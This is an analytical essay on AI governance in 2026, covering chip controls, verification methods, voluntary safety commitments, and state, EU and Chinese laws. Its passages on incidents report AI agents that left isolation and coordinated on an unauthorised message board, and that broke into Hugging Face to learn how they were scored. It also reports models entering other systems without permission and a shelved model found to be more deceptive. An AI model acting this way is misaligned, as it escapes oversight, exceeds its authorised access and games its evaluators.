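| Where it comes from | A small number of enrichment plants | A few companies, mostly in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands | Nature, laboratories and DNA suppliers |
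| Amount needed | About 25 kg of uranium-235 for a bomb | About 12,000 H100s for 10²⁶ operations in 100 days | One sample |
| Peaceful demand | Almost none at bomb grade | Enormous | Medical research |
| Whether the holder can copy it | No | No, but anyone with a trained model can copy that | Yes |

Most chips are in places the US government can reach. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. But there are so many chips that it is hard to notice when a few go missing. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) report in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China. If 12,000 chips were enough for a dangerous training run, a smuggler would need to divert fewer than one in a thousand.

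The largest data centres are easy to spot because they use so much electricity. OpenAI's drew up to 1.9 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025. At the same power per chip, 12,000 H100s would need about 13 megawatts, which would not stand out among ordinary data centres.

Chips are a better chokepoint than uranium in one respect, because they become outdated within a few years. A state that has made enough plutonium or enriched uranium can keep it for decades, whereas a developer cut off from new chips gradually falls behind. Smugglers would have to keep bringing in new shipments, and each would give investigators another chance to catch them.

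None of this helps much once someone has published a trained model. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that people can easily and cheaply remove an open model's safeguards by training it on harmful examples. A model is more like a germ than a bomb because anyone with one copy can make more. Running many copies still takes many chips, so chip controls could limit someone who wants to run large numbers of AI agents, but not a criminal who needs only one.

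### Whether the nuclear analogy misleads

Horowitz and Kahn think these differences are serious enough that governments should stop using nuclear non-proliferation as a model for AI. They give three reasons. First, AI is useful almost everywhere, while the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is a weapon. Second, AI has no input that governments can withhold as effectively as plutonium or enriched uranium. They expect Chinese companies to catch up in chipmaking eventually, partly because export controls give them a reason to try, and they expect better algorithms to reduce the number of chips developers need. Third, even an old and simple nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

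Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear inspectors can distinguish fairly clearly between peaceful and military work, because a country can run reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade. No such clear distinction exists for AI, because a model that helps chemists find drugs might also help someone make a nerve agent.

The second reason is weaker than it looks. Most of the 31 countries that learned to make bomb material never built a bomb, partly because of alliances and the threat of sanctions. In a comment on Horowitz and Kahn's article, a reader who said he had worked on non-proliferation agreements in the 1970s and 1980s made a similar point, noting that nine countries have nuclear weapons despite the controls on materials. The nuclear chokepoint didn't stop every country either, so an imperfect one for AI might still be useful if governments had other ways to persuade countries to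 comply.

The third reason could make a standard either easier or harder to enforce. If being slightly ahead is worth only slightly more, a developer gives up little by accepting a short delay to keep the rule. But no obvious event, like a first nuclear test, would show other governments that they had to act. And if superintelligence gave its creator a permanent advantage, as Horowitz and Kahn concede it might, the value of AI would no longer rise gradually.

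Their first reason is the strongest one against limiting who may have AI, but it is a much weaker objection to a safety standard, which lets developers sell AI for all its ordinary uses if they take precautions. Horowitz and Kahn prefer standards, and recommend learning from organisations such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. They don't explain how such bodies would stop a government from exempting its own developers.

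Researchers who use the nuclear comparison often know that the two technologies are different. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviewed 43 works and found that many use nuclear history as a warning or a source of ideas, neither of which requires a close resemblance. Some researchers conclude from the failure of the Baruch Plan that China would reject any AI agreement that locked in an American lead. Klyman and Piliero have doubts about the analogy, but they want the United States and China to share safety technology, as the Americans did with coded locks for nuclear weapons. They also suggest that each country tell the other before starting a large training run.

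Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, checking an AI agreement could be about as difficult as checking the nuclear agreements that worked. Governments would first need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. They would also need an initial system, even one with gaps, that they could quickly strengthen when they had the political will.

### Three ways to check

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) divides verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based methods. It describes these methods as complementary and varying in maturity. Whichever kind inspectors use, the governments must first turn a broad goal such as "safe AI" into specific claims that someone can check.

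Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of claims a company might make, such as that it is training a model with an agreed set of code and data, or that the model its researchers use internally is one that has passed certain tests. An inspector would need to check the second claim to enforce Amodei's proposed speed limit. Amodo sells its expertise in building verification tools, so it has an interest in governments wanting them.

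**Oversight** relies on people, such as auditors, inspectors and whistleblowers. The United Nations (2025) notes that American, European and Chinese rules already use audits and developers' reports, but that self-reporting can't replace outside checks. People can judge things that machines can't easily measure, such as whether a company took a worrying test result seriously. Oversight is the most mature kind of verification, since nuclear and chemical inspectors have used it for decades and Anthropic has begun to admit outside evaluators. Its main weakness is that inspectors may learn trade secrets.

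Proof is meant to solve that problem. Lawfare explains that a developer can run an agreed program on private data and prove to a foreign inspector that the result is correct, without revealing the data. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong suggests using similar methods to record which model a company ran and what the model did, in a form nobody could secretly change later.

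A simple version would work in four steps:

1. While training a model, the developer regularly saves a copy of it along with the data used since the last copy.
2. It sends the inspector a short code calculated from each record. The code reveals nothing useful about the record, but would no longer match if the developer altered it.
3. The inspector later picks some records at random.
4. A secure computer that both sides trust repeats those parts of the training and checks that the results match.

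The inspector doesn't need to repeat much of the work. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the inspector checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of catching the developer, whether there are 10,000 records or 10 million. If only 0.1% are false, the same 300 checks give a 26% chance, and the inspector would need about 3,000 to reach 95%.

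Zero-knowledge proofs, a more advanced method, would let the inspector check the work without a shared secure computer, but they are not yet practical enough to rely on for the largest models. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) treats them as a backup to adopt if they mature.

**Infrastructure** means equipment in or around the data centre. The same proposal would add network taps to existing data centres to record the traffic between machines. Inspectors could then tell whether the chips were training or running a model, and whether that model was approved. Other options include power meters and security features inside the chips.

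Verification systems are mostly still designs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that governments could check some agreements with existing hardware, and could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One approach would need specially made monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had inspected and trusted. The field is also small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May of just over 100 researchers and engineers on the technical foundations that verification would need.

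| Kind | What it could show | What it could miss | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Whether a company did its safety tests properly and acted on them | Anything that staff hide from inspectors | In use, but rarely with legal force |
| Proof | That a declared model came from declared code and data | Whether the agreed tests were any good | Works for small computations; unproven for the largest models |
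| Infrastructure | How much training a data centre did, and which models it ran | Chips in places without monitors | Mostly designs and prototypes |

All three are better at checking quantities than at judging safety. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on limits to training computation. It argues that developers should ideally have to make a convincing case that each model is safe, but that people understand AI safety too poorly for governments to verify such a case. A safety standard will therefore depend heavily on oversight, at least until researchers agree on what a good test is.

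### Finding a hidden developer

Checking a declared data centre is much easier than showing that no secret one exists. Inspectors faced the same problem with Iraq's nuclear sites in the 1980s. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten ways to find unauthorised training or data centres. Some need little or no help from the suspected country, some need its permission, and others depend on rules about the chips. A country can evade any one of them, so inspectors would have to combine several.

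Suppose, with invented numbers, that satellites and power records have a 20% chance of revealing a secret project, tracking missing chips has a 30% chance, and whistleblowers have a 30% chance. If the three methods are independent, the project stays hidden with probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 39%, so the chance of detection is about 61%. That would deter a developer if its loss from being caught were more than about 1.6 times its gain from cheating. A commercial developer would probably lose much more than that if it were cut off from new chips, but a government with its own chip factories might lose very little.

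Smaller projects are harder to find by any of these methods, because they use less power, fewer chips and fewer people who might talk. If the computation needed for a secret project fell threefold a year, one that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years. A few developers able to do dangerous work with 1,200 chips would be harder to monitor than 50 large ones, because inspectors might not know whom to inspect, whereas monitoring the large ones would mostly require hiring more inspectors.

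## Have AI developers kept voluntary safety standards?

The leading AI developers make their safety promises in public, so outsiders can check some of them, although secret projects may be hard to find. Some promises are much harder to keep than others. Publishing a safety policy requires almost no sacrifice, whereas a company that withholds a finished model loses sales and perhaps its lead. A company that has kept only the easy promises has not shown that a voluntary standard can bind it.

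### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government, which arranged the agreement jointly with South Korea, said they included companies from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the main terms were that each company would publish thresholds above which it considered a risk intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if its precautions could not keep the risk below them. The thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more companies signed later.

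METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has tracked the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with a published policy in December 2025, ten months after the French summit. Fewer had put the main Seoul promises into those policies:

| What the company had published | Companies, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| A safety policy of some kind | 12 |
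| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| All of the above | 6 |

The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. The eight signatories without a policy were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and three Chinese companies (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, also lists a Samsung framework for AI that runs on its own devices. Counting that framework would bring the total to 13.

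Most of the missing companies are far from the frontier, but Zhipu, now called Z.ai, matters more because it makes GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that hacked Firefox. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments. In December 2024 they and 15 other Chinese companies made separate pledges on safety teams, testing and transparency through a Chinese industry alliance. These pledges resemble the Seoul commitments but set no threshold at which a company must stop.

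Outside testing has a better record. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, four leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a report that three of the four had not given Britain's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) that access by late April 2024. Two years later, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

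Companies faced no penalty for missing the Seoul deadline, and several missed it. Safety policies first published since January 2026 are weaker evidence of voluntary compliance, because California began requiring the largest developers to publish them that month.

### Clauses about careless rivals

The Seoul commitments made no exception for companies whose rivals were careless. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each added one to their own policies:

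| Policy | What a rival would have to do | What the company must do before or after relaxing its rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the danger has changed, announce the decision, judge that it would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Fail to adopt similar precautions | Nothing specific |
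| Anthropic, 2025 | Reach a dangerous capability, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Nothing, because the strictest safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry | Publish regular risk reports and safety plans |

These clauses are unusually direct evidence that rivals can weaken a standard. Companies want to look reliable, so they have little reason to say that their safeguards depend on other companies unless they mean it.

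The companies also have a safety argument for the clauses, because one company's safeguards do little if the least careful developer can still cause the harm. Google DeepMind argues that some precautions are worth much less to society unless every relevant developer takes them.

The clauses make the number of developers matter more, because one careless rival is enough to trigger them. As a hypothetical example, if each rival independently had a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards in a given year, the chance of at least one such release that year would be 23% with five rivals and 64% with 20. A single release might then lead several companies to relax their rules at once.

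Clauses that let a developer relax its safety standard if a rival is less careful suggest that voluntary standards are fragile, but they give no reason to think the same companies would defy a law that bound all of them. A company that will keep a rule as long as others do is in an assurance game, and an enforceable rule would remove its excuse for relaxing. OpenAI's clause also limits the damage by requiring the company to stay more careful than the rival it is responding to.

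### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. In February 2026, it replaced this promise with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company still expects to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it is clearly in the lead and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant.

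Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while its competitors continued. The new policy adds that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic also gave three other reasons: its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done less than it had hoped, and no company could achieve the strictest level of security without government help.

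This is the strongest evidence in AI for the pessimists' view of competition. Anthropic, a company founded to make AI safer, gave up its most demanding promise and cited its competitors as a reason. It is weaker evidence that a growing number of developers was to blame, because only about five companies had the computing power to lead the field, and Anthropic was worried about those close to it, not the many organisations further behind. That fits Gan's model, in which competition does most of its damage while the industry is still small.

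Kaplan's explanation may also be too generous to his company. By 2026 a pause would have cost Anthropic far more revenue than in 2023, so it might have dropped the pledge even if its rivals had been more careful. Either way, a company that wrote its own rule could remove it before it forced a pause.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have done this mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

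The testing that companies had promised at Bletchley would not have prevented the trouble at Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside evaluators usually examined a model just before its release, but the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a nonprofit-turned-company that tests models for deception, would benefit if developers let evaluators work inside their companies, but the timing supports its argument that they should.

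OpenAI had also received warnings. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored its staff's security concerns months before the attack. According to company emails, executives wanted faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. This looks like the haste the pessimists would predict, although a company can rush even without a close rival.

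Other developers had similar problems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta disclosed a testing incident. All three companies had published safety policies.

### From a call to slow down to a White House accord

On 12 September, Amodei published his call for a slower pace. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that development should slow down. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called this a rare moment of agreement among competitors. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning that AI threatened humanity, and details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed people across the field.

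Agreeing in public required very little of the companies. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that any of them could have slowed down at any time, but that competition, profit and opposition from President Trump made it hard to slow down together. Altman did make one specific promise when he called Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt it too, without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption.

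The companies made their next shared promise on 29 September, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the White House also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Staff monitor the model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure it does not hack other systems.
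2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The six signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord mentions that governments might eventually turn its measures into law, but the White House announced no means of enforcing them. Trump said he expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misused the models, but this would not penalise a company that skips an audit.

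According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as self-regulation but thought it left important questions unanswered.

The accord has only six signatories, all American companies, far fewer than the Seoul commitments. Yet its four layers leave out the Seoul promise not to build a model whose risks a company can't control. This suggests that the number of developers isn't the main obstacle to a strong standard.

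### The first embedded evaluators

Anthropic was the first to put Amodei's plan for evaluators into practice. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, says Anthropic has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

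OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will review the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers. Three of the arrangements show how much the terms vary:

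| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November | 13 November |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training records and approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

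*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), published on the French technology site Clubic, emphasises that Anthropic could not silence METR. That is mostly right, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who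 is not on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, which would discourage an employee who wanted to report a problem quietly.

OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly meets the White House accord but breaks Altman's earlier pledge. These judgments can both be right because the accord calls only for an independent outside auditor or evaluator. He was still glad that OpenAI chose credible organisations when nobody was forcing it to.

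The rule about internal-only models is a serious weakness, because the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing. If Transluce finds a similar danger in a model that OpenAI has not released, it can tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public. The agreement also has some strengths, since Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and can report which access requests the company refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain publicly what limited its work.

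In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that even Anthropic's more generous arrangement can work. In his view, METR has too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to decline the audit.

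These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but it can still make a breach easier to detect. NPR reports that one recent outside assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research led to calls for new regulation. Evaluators can therefore publish findings that create trouble for the company, but like the utilities' own inspectors at Peach Bottom, they can't impose a penalty.

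### Restraint that cost something

OpenAI has provided the clearest examples of expensive restraint. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company said it now trains such models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

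OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI had presumably spent a great deal on training the model, and lost whatever it would have earned from selling it.

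Other sacrifices are harder to value. OpenAI put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. One of the company's rules, for example, delays its work modestly by requiring a 14-day wait before it uses a much more capable model to improve that model's successors.

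Sorting the promises by price gives a less flattering record than counting them:

| Promise | Kept by early December 2026? | Price of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety policy (20 companies) | By 12 at the last full count, not all on time | Very low |
| Let outsiders test models before release (4 companies) | Late at first, then more widely | Low |
| Give evaluators employee-like access (Anthropic) | Begun | Moderate |
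| Give evaluators employee-like access (OpenAI) | Not yet | Moderate |
| Hold back a model that fails safety tests (OpenAI) | Yes, with GPT-6.1 Astra | High |
| Stop training if safety falls behind (Anthropic) | Withdrawn in February 2026 | Potentially enormous |

The pauses and the shelved model show that a company will sometimes accept a loss while its rivals keep going, which the simplest version of the pessimists' argument rules out. But OpenAI acted after a humiliating accident, while it faced lawsuits and close attention from politicians, so releasing another badly behaved model could have hurt it more than waiting. American utilities also became much more careful after the accident at Three Mile Island. OpenAI's restraint is therefore better evidence that companies respond to the threat of losses than that they will keep a promise without that threat.

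OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models after it shelved its own. Meta launched its Muse Wonder models on 12 October. Anthropic released the record-breaking Fable 5.2 in November, eight weeks after Amodei called for a slower pace. Anthropic had probably been working on that model since well before OpenAI's decision, so the timing doesn't show that it sped up to take advantage. Anthropic had also taken a similar precaution in October by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

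OpenAI's delay was too short to be a severe test. Its September pause lasted 11 days, about an eighth of the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trailed the best proprietary models. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, less than two months after the planned release of the model it replaced. Keeping a powerful model off the market for a year while competitors sold theirs would be a much harder test, and no leading developer has yet done it.

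## Can governments bind AI developers at home and across borders?

No law had required OpenAI's September pause, so OpenAI decided when to end it. By the end of 2026, three American states and the European Union had passed laws aimed at the most powerful AI models, and the US government had forced one company to take two models off the market.

### What the laws require

| Law | Takes effect | Whom it mainly covers | How officials could learn of a breach |
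|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year | Incident reports and whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Frontier developers that earn over $500 million a year | Incident reports and a new state office |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Independent audits every year from 2028 |
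| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Anyone who offers a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in the EU | Incident reports, demands for documents and the EU's own tests |

The state laws mostly make each company follow its own rules. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The company has to follow the plan, but it largely decides what goes in it. It can also weaken the plan if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force in February, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and did not prevent the withdrawal.

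A vague plan is also hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that its own plan required for a model that good at hacking. OpenAI replied that the plan required those safeguards only for models that could also act alone for long periods, and that its wording was ambiguous.

Tougher versions of these laws failed. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, or $40 million for a $400 million training run. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with a maximum fine of $10 million for a first violation and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that cut the maximum fine to $1 million and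 removed the ban.

The EU's rules go further. A company that offers a model above the threshold must test it, reduce any "systemic" risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, wherever the company is based and however much it earns. Kumar and Manning also forecast that, at the end of 2026, the EU's lower threshold will cover about three times as many models as California's.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that they do.

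The European Commission has been able to fine these developers only since 2 August 2026, so the record is too short to show how strict it will be. The Commission may also be slow. It opened a case against the social network X under a different law in December 2023 and took two years to fine it €120 million. Developers could release several new frontier models in that time. However, the Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, which would have an effect much sooner than a fine.

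### What a breach would cost

The maximum fine for a first violation of New York's law is $1 million. The smallest company in the law's main category has $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine would equal less than 18 hours of revenue.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company earns $10 billion a year and has promised in its safety plan to spend two extra weeks testing a new model. The model would raise its revenue by 10%, so the delay costs it about $38 million. If the company skips the tests and has a 50% chance of being caught, the expected fine is $500,000. Even if it were certain to be caught, the fine would be too small to make it comply, and so would the $3 million maximum for later violations.

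The fine might not be the only loss, though. The table adds other possible losses one at a time. The figures for customers, lawsuits and lost European sales are invented, and the EU fine is the maximum, 3% of worldwide revenue:

| Losses if caught | Total loss | Expected loss at 50% detection | Does the company comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York fine | $1 million | $0.5 million | No |
| Also loses customers worth $50 million | $51 million | $25.5 million | No |
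| Also pays $30 million to settle a lawsuit | $81 million | $40.5 million | Just |
| Also pays the maximum EU fine | $381 million | $190.5 million | Yes |
| Also loses three months of European sales, worth $500 million | $881 million | $440.5 million | Yes |

The third row is fragile, because customers may not care much about a skipped test. If none of them left, the expected loss would fall to $15.5 million and the company would cheat. The last two rows are more secure because they depend on a regulator, but a company could avoid that regulator by staying out of Europe. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold some new Llama models from the EU, citing the unpredictability of European regulation.

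A small fine can still enforce a duty that is easy to meet. Publishing a safety plan takes some staff time, and hardly any company with $500 million in revenue would risk a fine and a scandal to avoid it. Accident reporting is harder to enforce with a small fine, because a report could frighten customers and attract lawsuits. Independent audits like those in Illinois may help most with accident reporting, since they make it more likely that someone will find a hidden accident.

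Each state law applies automatically to any company that crosses its threshold, so an increase in the number of developers does little to weaken it. Federal action could weaken the state laws much more. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could replace them with a weaker federal law.

### Suing after the damage

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. He calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" under state law and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them.

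*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports Bonta's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Even if true, that is a weak defence, because a danger that every laboratory knows about is easier to foresee.

A lawsuit over nuisance or deception doesn't need a detailed safety standard, because the laws against them cover all kinds of businesses. Lawsuits can therefore deal with accidents that no legislator imagined. But a developer can't easily tell in advance how much care will satisfy a judge, and may not find out for many years. Santa Clara County sued paint companies in 2000 over lead in old houses, and the case ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement.

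Taking away a company's profits may also be a weak penalty for an accident during testing. OpenAI was not selling the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a court might struggle to determine how much the company earned from its carelessness. An order to change its practices could cost OpenAI much more, especially if a judge appointed someone to supervise its tests.

Because the deception claim punishes a company for falling short of its public promises, a cautious lawyer might advise other developers to promise less. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring large developers to publish a plan, but the plan can be modest.

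The biggest weakness of penalties imposed after an accident is that the worst accidents could cost more than the developer can pay. A company worth $500 billion that causes $5 trillion of damage can lose at most a tenth of what it has cost other people. It therefore has too little reason to prevent such an accident, even if it is certain to lose in court. The laws that require precautions are meant to apply before anyone is hurt.

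### The June withdrawal order

The US government acted much faster in June. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the request of officials.

This easily met the compliance condition. A company can't secretly sell a model to the public, so the chance of detection was close to 100%. The loss from disobeying could also have been severe, since deliberately breaking American export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison. By complying, Anthropic gave up 19 days of sales of its best models but could continue its research.

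The episode shows that a government can bind a leading developer almost at once, and that competition among frontier companies didn't protect Anthropic from the order. But it is weak evidence that a government can enforce a safety *standard*, because officials had not published one that Anthropic could have met. An executive order that month had set up a "voluntary framework" under which companies could give the government access to models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

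Officials' discretion makes a penalty less useful as an incentive. The compliance condition assumes that a developer avoids punishment by keeping the rule, but that isn't guaranteed if nobody knows the rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a withdrawal order costs a company $100 million, and that a careless company has a 60% chance of getting one. If a careful company has no chance, precautions save $60 million on average. If officials are hard to predict and a careful company has a 40% chance, precautions save only $20 million on average, so the company has a third as much reason to be careful even though the government is just as powerful.

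An unpublished rule also makes favouritism easier, because a company that officials dislike can't point to the requirements it has met. Foreign governments can't adopt or check a standard they haven't seen.

### China's rules for its own developers

China has regulated AI services nationally for longer than the United States. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to follow the Interim Measures. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must pass a security assessment and register the service with the government. The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

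Under a technical standard for the tests, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. Most of the 31 risks the standard lists concern content, such as threats to "core socialist values", discrimination and violations of privacy. In September 2025 a government-backed committee also published a framework that discusses people losing control of AI, but it is voluntary.

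This is good evidence that a government can bind a large number of developers. Hundreds of services went through the process because their owners wanted Chinese customers and had no other legal way to reach them. But the Communist Party cares a great deal about controlling political speech, and it may be less willing to delay Chinese companies over a risk that seems remote.

The Interim Measures also exempt research and products that a company doesn't offer to the public. They regulate services inside mainland China, so they don't apply to someone abroad who downloads and runs an open-weight Chinese model such as GLM-5.3. China therefore regulates a chatbot in Shanghai much more strictly than the same model run by a hacker abroad.

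### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. After their May summit in Beijing, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the summit's new channels for dialogue uncertain. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials would discuss the risks of frontier models before Xi visited Washington. These were the first talks on AI between the two governments under the Trump administration.

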